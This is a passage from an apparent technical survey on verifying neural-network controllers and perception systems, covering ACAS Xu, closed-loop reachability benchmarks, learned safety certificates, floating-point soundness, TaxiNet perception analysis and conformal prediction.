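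The table took up about two gigabytes, too much for the certified computers on many aircraft. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, which reduced the storage by a factor of about 1,000. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs, which describe the aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds. In simulations, the networks performed about as well as the table. This did not prove them safe, because a network can be close to the table on average and still give the wrong advice in some situations.

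In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented a verifier called Reluplex and tested it mainly on these networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It allows a neuron's output to disagree temporarily with the ReLU function, repairs these disagreements one at a time, and splits into cases only when repeated repairs fail to resolve them. The researchers wrote ten properties to check, including one that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A successful proof covers every combination of inputs in the stated ranges, which simulation cannot do.

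Checking four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each gives 186 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. Not every failure is dangerous, since one of the properties only requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow.

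These proofs each cover a single piece of advice, but whether aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move in response. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed this closed loop under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice immediately, and another aircraft that flies straight. They worked backwards from collisions to try to prove that no safe starting state leads to one. The proof failed, and refining the analysis produced encounters in which the original networks steer the aircraft into a collision. The Reluplex proofs remain valid, but the properties they establish are not enough to rule out collisions.

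### Following the closed loop forward

Closed-loop reachability starts from a set of possible initial states. The verifier bounds the network's outputs over this set, then uses the equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every state the machine could reach before the next decision. It repeats both steps from the new set. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the period covered, which is often only a few seconds.

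Small errors in the calculated bounds can grow quickly when each step starts from the result of the last. Suppose the controller reads x and outputs u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. The state then halves at every step. If x starts in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 0.5] for u and [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. The second interval is too wide because the calculation does not account for the fact that u is negative when x is positive. After ten steps, the calculated interval extends to about 58 in each direction, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

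Verifiers therefore track how the output depends on the state, for example with a linear bound on u in terms of x, although a linear bound on a strongly curved function is never exact. They can also divide the initial set into smaller pieces and follow each separately, but halving the range of each of 12 state variables already gives 4,096 pieces.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 such problems. The organisers don't rank the tools. Three of the problems illustrate the range of results:

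| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with 12 state variables, 5 seconds | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Mobile robot, ordinary training, 6 seconds | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Mobile robot, training on sets of states, 6 seconds | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 seconds | not proved | no result | not proved |

For the drone, CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only for an initial set whose ranges were 100 times narrower. The two mobile robot controllers have the same structure and task, but the second was trained on whole sets of states instead of single ones, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster. Engineers who know they'll need a proof can therefore make it easier by changing how they train the controller.

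In the docking problem, simulated spacecraft behave well, but the set CORA calculates grows until it is useless, even though the model has only four state variables. Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety condition, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance from the other spacecraft. They also note that frequent decisions make the bounds more pessimistic. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in the ten seconds covered. The researchers had to shrink the initial range of each of the four variables to 40 per cent of its original width before CORA could prove that this controller works. The proof covers less than 3 per cent of the original set by volume.

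None of the controllers had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, whereas the single-network competition now includes networks with millions of parameters. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach became considerably faster. Its proof for one double pendulum, for example, took 14 minutes instead of 40.

The results also depend on details of the model. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, while the other three model it as updating its command at fixed intervals. A controller for a single pendulum violates its specification in the continuous model, but the other tools proved it correct in the fixed-interval model. A proof for one version therefore can't be relied on for the other, even though engineers might regard the difference as a minor simplification.

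One of the problems is VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend. It uses nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above another aircraft and is descending towards it. The specification requires the vertical distance between them to stay above 100 feet for ten seconds.

The pilot can choose among several accelerations that comply with an advisory. If the pilot always chooses the middle one, the specification holds for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and fails for 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest together, the specification holds only for 19.5. CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight results, and each result took less than half a second to compute.

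Even the second set of results doesn't cover every sequence of choices a pilot could make. A choice that looks worst now might lead to better advice later, so another sequence could be more dangerous. The violations don't prove that the aircraft would nearly collide, because the specification covers only the first ten seconds of the encounter and the aircraft don't lose horizontal separation until 25 seconds in.

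### Learning the proof as well as the controller

A reachability proof covers only a fixed time horizon, but a barrier function can guarantee safety indefinitely by describing a safe set in which the controller can always keep the system. A Lyapunov function similarly proves stability. It is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, and it decreases as the system moves, so the system must approach the target. Such functions are called certificates.

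Finding a certificate by hand is difficult, so researchers train a neural network to act as one. A learner proposes a function that satisfies the certificate's conditions at many sample states. A verifier looks for any state where they fail. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its examples and tries again. If the verifier shows that no such state exists, the function is a valid certificate, however it was found.

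Take the braking car again, with distance d, speed v of up to 10 m/s and braking of 5 m/s². Suppose the learner proposes

h = d − v

so that the safe set consists of states where the distance in metres is at least the speed in metres per second. Under full braking, d changes at rate −v and v at rate −5, so h changes at rate 5 − v. Above 5 m/s this is negative, and the verifier might return d = 10, v = 10 as a counterexample. A car in this state can just stop in time, but it would leave the proposed set on the way, so the proof fails.

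The learner needs a function that demands more distance at high speeds, and might next propose

h = d − v − ReLU(v − 5)

The verifier splits this into two cases, as with the two-neuron network. Under full braking, h still changes at rate 5 − v below 5 m/s, and at rate 10 − v above it. Neither rate is negative at the allowed speeds where it applies, so the car can always stay in the set. The certificate requires 15 m at 10 m/s, although 10 m would be enough. With more neurons, the learner could fit the exact curve more closely.

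This loop isn't guaranteed to terminate. The learner may keep fixing one counterexample and creating another, or the verifier may run out of time. A failed run doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, because a suitable certificate may exist that the learner never proposed.

VNN-COMP includes two sets of learned certificates. The first, cersyve, comes from a 2025 method by Yujie Yang and others that uses verification to guide training. It contains control tasks with two to six state variables. Its proposers combined the certificate, controller and equations of motion into one network so that a general-purpose verifier can check them together. In 2026, three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates and finding counterexamples to the other six. Each problem covers the whole bounded state space, unlike a robustness problem.

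The second set concerns a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, 68 of them with proofs. Two other tools, PyRAT and NNV, found some counterexamples but proved nothing, so success still depends heavily on the choice of verifier. To keep the problem simple, the proposers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The proofs therefore apply to this approximation. They would extend to the original equations only if someone also bounded the difference between the two and the certificate had enough margin to absorb it.

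Learned certificates in these 2025 and 2026 benchmarks handle systems with up to six state variables, while the reachability tools followed a drone with 12 for five seconds. Six variables are already too many for a fine grid. A certificate avoids the grid, but the verifier must still prove the certificate's conditions over the whole region, and the number of cases can grow quickly with each added variable.

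### Extracting a controller that can be checked

A controller for a POMDP usually needs memory. A recurrent neural network's memory is a list of numbers that it updates after every observation. These numbers can take a practically unlimited range of values, so a model checker can't list all the combinations of memory and environment states.

Steven Carr, Nils Jansen and Ufuk Topcu proposed a way round this in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020). They assume that the POMDP, including its probabilities, is known. Their method has four steps:

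1. Train a recurrent network to perform the task.
2. Pass its memory through a bottleneck of B units, each of which rounds its value to −1, 0 or 1. The memory then has at most 3ᴮ states, and the result is a finite controller that may choose actions at random.
3. Combine this controller with the POMDP and use a model checker to calculate the probability of satisfying the specification.
4. If the probability is too low, use the model checker's output to find the states responsible. Then either increase B or train the network further on those states, and extract a new controller.

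In the earlier example, a robot must drive past one door to reach the charger behind the next, and each command works with probability 0.6. With B = 1, the memory has three states, enough to count two commands, so the success probability is 0.84. The check fails if the specification requires 0.9. With B = 2, the memory has nine states, and a controller that counts eight commands succeeds with probability above 0.999.

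Larger values of B soon require a lot of computation. Eight units allow 6,561 memory states, and the model checker may have to combine each with every state of the POMDP. But 3ᴮ is only an upper limit, and the extracted controller may use far fewer memory states in practice.

The proof covers the extracted controller, not the network it came from. Rounding the memory can change which action the controller chooses, and one different action can lead to a different sequence of observations. The guarantee holds only if engineers install the finite controller that passed the check, even if the original network earned slightly more reward in simulation.

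Carr and colleagues reported results within 2 per cent of the optimum on benchmarks with known optimal values. Their longer article, *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021), describes controllers for POMDPs with up to millions of states, about 1,000 times as many as comparable methods could handle. Like other searches for finite-memory controllers, the method can't prove that a task is impossible.

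### When rounding breaks the proof

Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but a real computer rounds the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last binary digit. The result can therefore depend on the order of operations. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

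In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that floating-point errors can invalidate verification results. For an ordinary trained image classifier, they found slightly altered images that changed the network's answer, even though a complete verifier had declared such images impossible. They also constructed networks that made a less precise verifier give wrong results. The failures came from treating approximate arithmetic as exact, both in the network and in the verifier.

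A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding its bounds outwards, so that they contain the network's exact mathematical output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this theoretical soundness and argue that it isn't enough. The machine that runs the network also rounds, and its output may lie outside those bounds. Practical soundness requires bounds that contain whatever the deployed network computes, even when the order of operations varies from run to run.

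To demonstrate the difference, Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of operations and change their behaviour accordingly. A neuron that computes the sum above outputs 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so it can act as a switch, and later layers can amplify its effect. Such a network could pass verification and then behave differently on the processor where it is installed. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

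These networks were designed to deceive, so the result doesn't show that ordinary controllers often fail in this way. It matters most when the engineer didn't train the network and has reason to distrust whoever did. For a network trained in good faith, the main risk is a property that holds only narrowly. If an output must stay below 1.5, a rounding error of 0.0001 is harmless when the proven bound is 1 but could break the property when the bound is 1.49999. An engineer can therefore ask for a margin, but someone still has to calculate how large the rounding error can be on the actual machine.

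VNN-COMP faces the same problem when it checks counterexamples. Until 2025, it accepted inputs that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. The 2026 rules specify one version of the software that runs the network. A counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the property on that software with no tolerance. A counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns points but doesn't refute the proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results could still change on a different implementation.

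Engineers can reduce this uncertainty for a controller by verifying the version they will install, at its actual precision, and by fixing the processor and the order of operations. If a later update speeds up the program by reordering its sums, the old proof may no longer apply, even though the weights are the same. Szász and colleagues argue that bounds valid for every possible deployment are much harder to compute than the bounds verifiers compute now.

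## What can be promised when the learned part is perception?

The controllers in the previous section read a few measured numbers, so engineers could state which outputs were acceptable for which inputs. A network that interprets camera images has no such specification. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels has 216,000 numbers, and nobody can write a formula that picks out the combinations that show a pedestrian. The network is supposed to report a pedestrian whenever one is there, but that requirement is about the street, and the network receives only an image of it.

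A proof of robustness doesn't fill this gap. If a network mistakes a pedestrian in a dark coat for a shadow in one image, such a proof would show only that it makes the same mistake on every image that differs slightly from that one.

Researchers therefore usually leave the network unproved and try to bound the effect of its errors within a proof about the whole closed loop.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

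A common test case is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line from each camera image. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

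Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replace the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it gave each answer. These are the results for heading, where "straight" means within about 12 degrees of the line:

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
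|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A Markov chain combines the percentages, used as transition probabilities, with a similar table for distance and simple models of the controller and the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft is on the line and heading straight. At the published rates, the controller wrongly turns right with probability 0.27. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right, and the controller turns right again with probability 0.037. The model counts this second turn as exceeding 35 degrees, so the aircraft has about a 1 per cent chance of violating the requirement within two decisions.

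The researchers also added a guard that looks for patterns of neuron activity associated with large errors. If it finds one, the system discards the image and takes another. The guard accepted 82 per cent of the images, and the network's accuracy for heading on these was 76 per cent, up from 70 per cent. The probability of turning too far within two decisions fell to about 0.4 per cent.

The model checker PRISM takes less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30 steps, because the size of the model doesn't depend on the size of the network. PRISM's result is exact for the model, up to rounding, but the error rates in the model are estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals that account for this, but within a two-hour limit they could cover only four steps. Even then, they had to leave out errors that never appeared in the data. For example, TaxiNet never placed the aircraft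 to the left of the line in 629 images taken far to the right of it, which is compatible with a true error rate of almost 0.5 per cent.

### Synthesising a controller for a network that errs

The TaxiNet analysis takes the controller as given. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that uses error rates to synthesise a controller. DeepDECS also runs checks on each prediction so that the controller can be more cautious when a prediction looks unreliable.

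The researchers used two checks. A prediction passes the first if the network's confidence, adjusted to match its accuracy, is at least 0.8, and the second if no small change to the input would change the prediction. Predictions that pass are right more often, by an amount measured on a test set, but neither check proves that a prediction is right.

In their first case study, a mobile robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the robot either goes ahead or waits and looks again. These are the results for 49,000 test samples with the confidence check:

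| Check | True situation | Predicted collision | Predicted clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | collision course | 2,302 | 180 |
| Passed | clear | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| Failed | collision course | 2,786 | 353 |
| Failed | clear | 8,447 | 8,571 |

By assumption, a quarter of encounters in the model are on a collision course. If the robot goes ahead whenever the network predicts "clear", it does so in 61 per cent of encounters, and 3.9 per cent of these moves are on a collision course. If it also requires the check to pass, it goes ahead in only 44 per cent of encounters and waits in the rest, but the share of moves on a collision course falls to 1.8 per cent.

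DeepDECS searches for the best compromises between safety and speed. It starts from a Markov model of the robot that assumes perfect perception, then adds the network's errors and the outcomes of the checks. The controller waits with a set probability after each combination of prediction and check outcome. The researchers varied these probabilities in steps of 0.1, and PRISM evaluated each resulting controller. The method discarded any controller with less than a 0.9 probability of completing the journey without a collision, and kept those that no other controller beat on both safety and journey time.

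The second case study concerns a car that drives itself but may ask its driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from eye movements, heart rate and other data, and the controller chooses among visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. The requirements limit the expected risk and the expected nuisance to the driver over a 45-minute trip. There were too many possible controllers to try them all, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which took five hours on five processors. The search can miss better controllers, but PRISM still calculates the risk and nuisance of each controller the search finds.

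In both studies, using the checks gave better compromises than using the predictions alone. Calinescu and colleagues prove that an extra check can never make the best available controllers worse, because a controller can ignore a useless check and do the opposite of what a usually wrong one indicates. In practice, the second check added much less than the first. Running the checks took between 0.2 and 110 milliseconds per prediction.

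The proof covers the controller's behaviour in the Markov model. The error rates, the share of encounters on a collision course and the chance of meeting another agent are estimates that the method treats as exact. Both networks take a short list of measurements as input instead of images, and the robot's data came from a simulator. The method would work the same way with images, since it needs only the network's predictions and the outcomes of the checks.

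### Assumptions computed backwards

An engineer can also ask which errors the closed loop can tolerate. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, answer this for TaxiNet without using the network at all. Their algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Combine the models of the controller and the aircraft, and allow the perception system to produce any estimate at any time.
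2. Check that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct. If it isn't, the fault lies in the controller or the model of the aircraft.
3. Work backwards from the unsafe states, and forbid every estimate after which the aircraft can no longer be sure of avoiding them.

The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption. A perception system keeps the aircraft safe in this model if and only if it satisfies the assumption. As in the game between the robot and the cart, the algorithm deletes whatever leads to failure, here estimates rather than states.

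When the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the line and pointing more than about 12 degrees to the right, it must turn left. In the simplest version of the model, which has three positions and three headings, three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left: "right of the line, pointing right", "right of the line, pointing straight" and "near the line, pointing right". The network can therefore misjudge either the position or the heading and the controller may still turn left. With the published error rates, TaxiNet gets both right only 31 per cent of the time in this state, but its estimate produces a left turn 74 per cent of the time.

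Engineers can train and test the network against such conditions, and the researchers' industrial partner has used them to help work out its requirements. The survey by Mitra and colleagues describes a 2018 proposal that instead began by proving properties of the network for groups of similar inputs. The proven properties weren't necessarily strong enough to make the whole system safe.

Nobody can prove that TaxiNet will satisfy the assumption on every image, so the researchers use the assumption as a monitor that stops the aircraft when the network produces an estimate the assumption forbids. The true position isn't available during operation, so the monitor has to work it out from the network's estimates alone. It can do this because the model has a known starting position, the estimates determine the commands, and each command has exactly one outcome. In the simplest model, the monitor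 has seven states, one for each safe combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. If a crosswind pushed the real aircraft sideways, the monitor's calculated position would be wrong and the guarantee would fail.

The computation handles finer models too. With 101 positions and three headings, the monitor has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

PRISM confirmed that the monitored aircraft never breaks either requirement in the model. But the probability of an emergency stop approaches 1 as the journey gets longer. With the error rates above, the monitor stops the aircraft by the second estimate in about 8 per cent of journeys. A more accurate network delays the stop but doesn't prevent it. The guarantee holds however badly the network performs, but with a bad network the monitor stops the aircraft too soon for it to be useful.

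### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a relation M(s, ŝ) that limits how far the estimate ŝ may be from the true state s. The simplest contract sets one maximum error for all states, but the limit can also depend on the state.

For example, the braking car needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. Suppose a camera's distance estimates can be wrong by up to 5 per cent, which is 5 m at 100 m. If the contract allows an error of 5 m everywhere, the car must start braking when the estimate is 15 m. If the contract instead limits the error to 5 per cent of the true distance, the car can wait until the estimate is 10.5 m, because the obstacle must then be at least 10 m away.

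According to Mitra and colleagues, the argument has two parts. An engineer uses the methods for systems without learned components to prove that the system is safe whenever every estimate satisfies the contract. The engineer then checks, on collected data, how well the network's estimates satisfy the contract. An algorithm can look for a contract that makes the proof succeed and fits as much of the data as possible. Researchers have applied this to simulated lane keeping, automated landing and formation flight.

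The method can also identify the conditions in which a system is safe. The engineer starts with a wide range of conditions and computes a contract for it. If the contract is too loose for the proof to succeed, the engineer narrows the range and tries again. Researchers used this procedure to find safe ranges of ambient light and sun angles for automated landing.

No verifier can prove the second part, because the contract refers to a true state that isn't among the network's inputs. A monitor can't check it directly without the true state, but it can calculate which true states are compatible with the current estimate and choose an action that is safe for all of them.

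### Models of the camera

If a model can produce the image for each state, the network becomes part of an ordinary verification problem. In 2022, Sydney Katz and others trained such a model for an aircraft taxiing task like TaxiNet's. Their model, called a generator, is a neural network that turns the aircraft's state and a few random numbers into a plausible camera image. They connected it to the controller network, and the combined network takes the state and the random numbers as inputs instead of a whole image, so closed-loop verification tools can handle it.

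Mitra and colleagues note that the resulting safety guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. Katz's team therefore also measured how well the generator covers the range of plausible images. If the generator cannot produce images like those of a wet taxiway reflecting the sky, for example, the proof does not apply to them.

Other researchers calculate the images from geometry. One method models a synthetic scene as triangles and computes exactly what an ideal camera would record from each position. It divides the space into regions from which the camera records identical images, so the verifier needs to run the network only once per region. This method doesn't rely on a trained generator, but the largest scenes had only about 800 triangle edges and took about an hour. The guarantee also covers only the modeled scene.

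The methods use different stand-ins for the camera and network, so their guarantees depend on different conditions:

| Method | Stand-in for camera and network | Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error rates | probabilities of each estimate | probability of meeting the requirement | the rates are right and don't depend on earlier errors |
| Computed assumption with monitor | any estimate at all | safety in every run, possibly by stopping | the models of controller and motion are right |
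| Perception contract | any estimate within the contract | safety in every run | every estimate in use satisfies the contract |
| Generator | images the generator can produce | safety in every run with such images | real images are among them |
| Geometric camera model | calculated images of one scene | safety in every run in that scene | the real scene matches the model |

### When errors come together

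A Markov model with measured error rates treats each error as independent of earlier ones. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of images, and a car hits the pedestrian only if the network misses them in three frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. If low sun causes every miss and lasts for all three frames, the probability is close to 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times higher.

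Even a rare common cause matters. If only one miss in a hundred comes from such glare and the rest are independent, the probability of three misses in a row is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the model predicts. The table of error rates would be the same in all these cases, because it counts single images and doesn't record which were consecutive. A larger test set would therefore make the 1 per cent estimate more precise without revealing the problem.

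The TaxiNet guard depends on the same assumption. It rejects 17.9 per cent of images, and the system aborts if it rejects ten in a row. In the model, the probability of an abort at any one decision is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But the next image shows almost the same view in the same light. If whatever spoiled the first image also spoils the other nine, the probability could be as high as 17.9 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume independent samples from a fixed distribution, and describe relaxing this assumption as challenging but important.

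Part of the remedy is to include the common cause of errors in the model. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet's heading estimates were right for 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. If half of all journeys took place in the dark, a combined table of error rates would give an error rate of 27 per cent and a 2.1 per cent probability of three errors in a row. Separate tables would put that probability at 0.07 per cent in bright light and 9.8 per cent in the dark, an average of 4.9 per cent. The combined table would therefore underestimate the probability by more than half on average and by nearly four-fifths in the dark.

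Their method divides a journey into scenarios, each with one condition and a fixed number of steps. For each scenario, it calculates the probability of an error from each starting state and the distribution of states at the end. Multiplying these results gives the risk for any chosen sequence of scenarios. Other rules bound the risk when the order of the conditions is unknown, so the engineer doesn't need to predict when a cloud will pass. Watson and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated racing car, with a scenario for each kind of track segment.

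Someone still has to think of each condition and collect images of it. Within a scenario, the model again treats errors as independent, but dirt on the lens could spoil every image of a journey in bright light. It could also affect the distance and heading estimates together, whereas the published TaxiNet models sample these two errors independently.

Perception contracts don't require errors to be independent, because the proof covers every sequence of estimates that satisfies the contract, including one in which each estimate is wrong in the same direction. But the proof applies only if every estimate satisfies the contract. If 1 per cent of estimates violate it independently, 63 per cent of journeys with 100 frames contain at least one violation. If the violations all occur in the same few journeys, as few as 1 per cent of journeys are affected. Clustered errors are therefore more dangerous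 than scattered ones for a system that can tolerate isolated errors, but less dangerous for a system that can't tolerate any. Engineers can learn how errors cluster only by testing the network on whole journeys, with the frames in order. Mitra and colleagues leave models of perception that account for such sequences to future work.

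## What do guarantees drawn from data promise, and how long do they hold?

TaxiNet's error rates came from a finite set of images, so they could be wrong by chance. Statistical methods can limit this risk without a model of the network or its surroundings, but the guarantees apply only while the system receives the same kind of data.

### Testing without failures

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives, for small p,

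p ≈ 3/n

because ln 20 is about 3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For the 21 flights of DARPA's modified F-16, this gives 14 per cent, close to the exact figure of 13.

The rule becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. Showing that a flight control system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Engineers who tested ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,155 years to see one failure.

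They also asked whether the record of past repairs could shorten the test. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A system that processes ten inputs per second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but the last of these bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to show up. Running several separately written programs and letting them vote doesn't avoid the problem, because calculating their combined failure rate would require assuming that they fail independently, and no feasible test can establish this at such low failure rates.

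Cars have a less demanding benchmark. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that self-driving cars match the human injury rate.

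Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. This record shows only that their death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, a limit over 200 times the human rate. A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles needed to show a rate as low as the human one in under seven weeks, but this would expose the public to cars not yet shown to be safe.

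These figures also depend on the failure rate staying the same throughout the test. Miles driven in dry weather provide little evidence about the failure rate in snow, and if engineers replace the driving software halfway through, the earlier miles are evidence about a different system.

### Conformal prediction

A car that plans a path past pedestrians has to predict where they will be and leave room for mistakes. Conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate how much room is enough:

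1. Train a predictor on one set of recorded runs.
2. Apply the predictor to K other runs, called calibration runs, and record its error in each.
3. Choose the risk δ that the bound may be too small. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. Use this error as the bound for the next run.

With 99 calibration errors and a risk of 5 per cent, the bound is the 95th smallest error. If the next run comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it doesn't exceed the bound.

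This argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works or on the shape of the error distribution. A bad predictor still gets a valid bound, though a large one. The runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same runs is equally likely. Independent runs from a fixed distribution are exchangeable.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), gives the minimum number of calibration runs as (1 − δ)/δ, which is 19 for a risk δ of 5 per cent. With 18 runs, the bound in step 3 would be the 19th smallest of 18 errors, which does not exist, so the only valid bound is infinity.

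Longer plans need more data if the designer splits the allowed risk across the steps. For a 20-step plan, allowing each step a risk of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 keeps the total risk to at most 5 per cent. Each bound then requires at least 399 calibration runs, and with exactly 399 the bound is the largest error seen at that step. A different method divides the errors at each step by a typical error for that step and keeps only the largest result from each run. With only one number per run, the designer doesn't have to split the risk, and 19 runs are again enough for a finite bound.

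### From an error bound to a safe path

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses these bounds in a receding-horizon planner. If the car must stay at least 0.5 m from a pedestrian and the calibrated bound on the prediction error is 0.8 m, the planner keeps the car at least 1.3 m from the pedestrian's predicted position. The real distance is then at least 0.5 m as long as the prediction is wrong by at most 0.8 m.

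In general, the planner requires

c(x, ŷ) ≥ L · C

where x is the car's planned position, ŷ is the pedestrian's predicted position and C is the bound. The function c gives the safety margin, here the distance minus 0.5 m. L is the most that c can change when the pedestrian moves by one metre, which is 1 in this example.

The car makes new predictions each time it plans. If a plan that satisfies the constraint exists at every step, the car stays safe throughout the journey with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem doesn't cover cases where pedestrians leave the car with no such plan.

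The researchers first tested the planner on a simulated robot among three pedestrians, with 2,000 calibration runs, 20 steps and a risk of 5 per cent. Every prediction made at the start stayed within its bound in 498 of 500 test runs (99.6 per cent). The rate was well above the required 95 per cent because splitting the risk equally is cautious. Planning again at each step lowered the average penalty for high speeds from 414 to 367.

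The other test used a simulated car at an intersection with four pedestrians. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs. That result is consistent with the theorem, but the experiment didn't meet all of the theorem's conditions. Each journey had 60 steps, but the researchers split the 5 per cent risk over only 30 because they had limited data, so the risks for all 60 steps add up to 10 per cent. For each number of steps ahead, they used the smallest of the bounds calculated at different times. They also let the planner relax the safety constraint when it couldn't find a plan, because the simulated car moved differently from the planner's model.

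### What the probability covers

The 95 per cent is an average over both the calibration runs and the next run, so the true probability that the next error stays within the bound can be lower for a particular calibration set. With 99 calibration runs, that probability is below 91 per cent for about one set in 20. With 999 runs, it is below about 94 per cent for the same share of sets.

The designer can instead ask for 95 per cent confidence, over possible calibration sets, that the bound will hold in at least 95 per cent of future runs. A simple formula in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues requires about 640 calibration runs. An exact calculation requires only 59 if the designer uses the largest error as the bound. It takes the same number of failure-free trials to show that a failure rate is below 5 per cent, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

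Even this stronger guarantee is an average over future runs. Suppose 90 per cent of journeys take place by day, and the bound fails in 1 per cent of those but in 41 per cent of night journeys. The overall failure rate is still the promised 5 per cent. No method can guarantee 95 per cent for every situation without further assumptions. Designers can divide each error by an estimate of how difficult the situation is, which makes the bound larger at night. This may even out the risk, but the guarantee is still for the average.

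In the scenario approach, designers use sample situations, or scenarios, to choose a design rather than to check a finished one. They look for the best design that works in every scenario. In a convex problem with one adjustable number, such as the distance at which a car starts to brake, 59 scenarios give 95 per cent confidence that the design will fail in at most 5 per cent of new situations. With ten adjustable numbers, the same guarantee takes 311 scenarios, because a more flexible design can fit the peculiarities of the samples. The basic theory applies to convex problems, where any locally best solution is also the best overall. Researchers have recently extended it to nonconvex problems.

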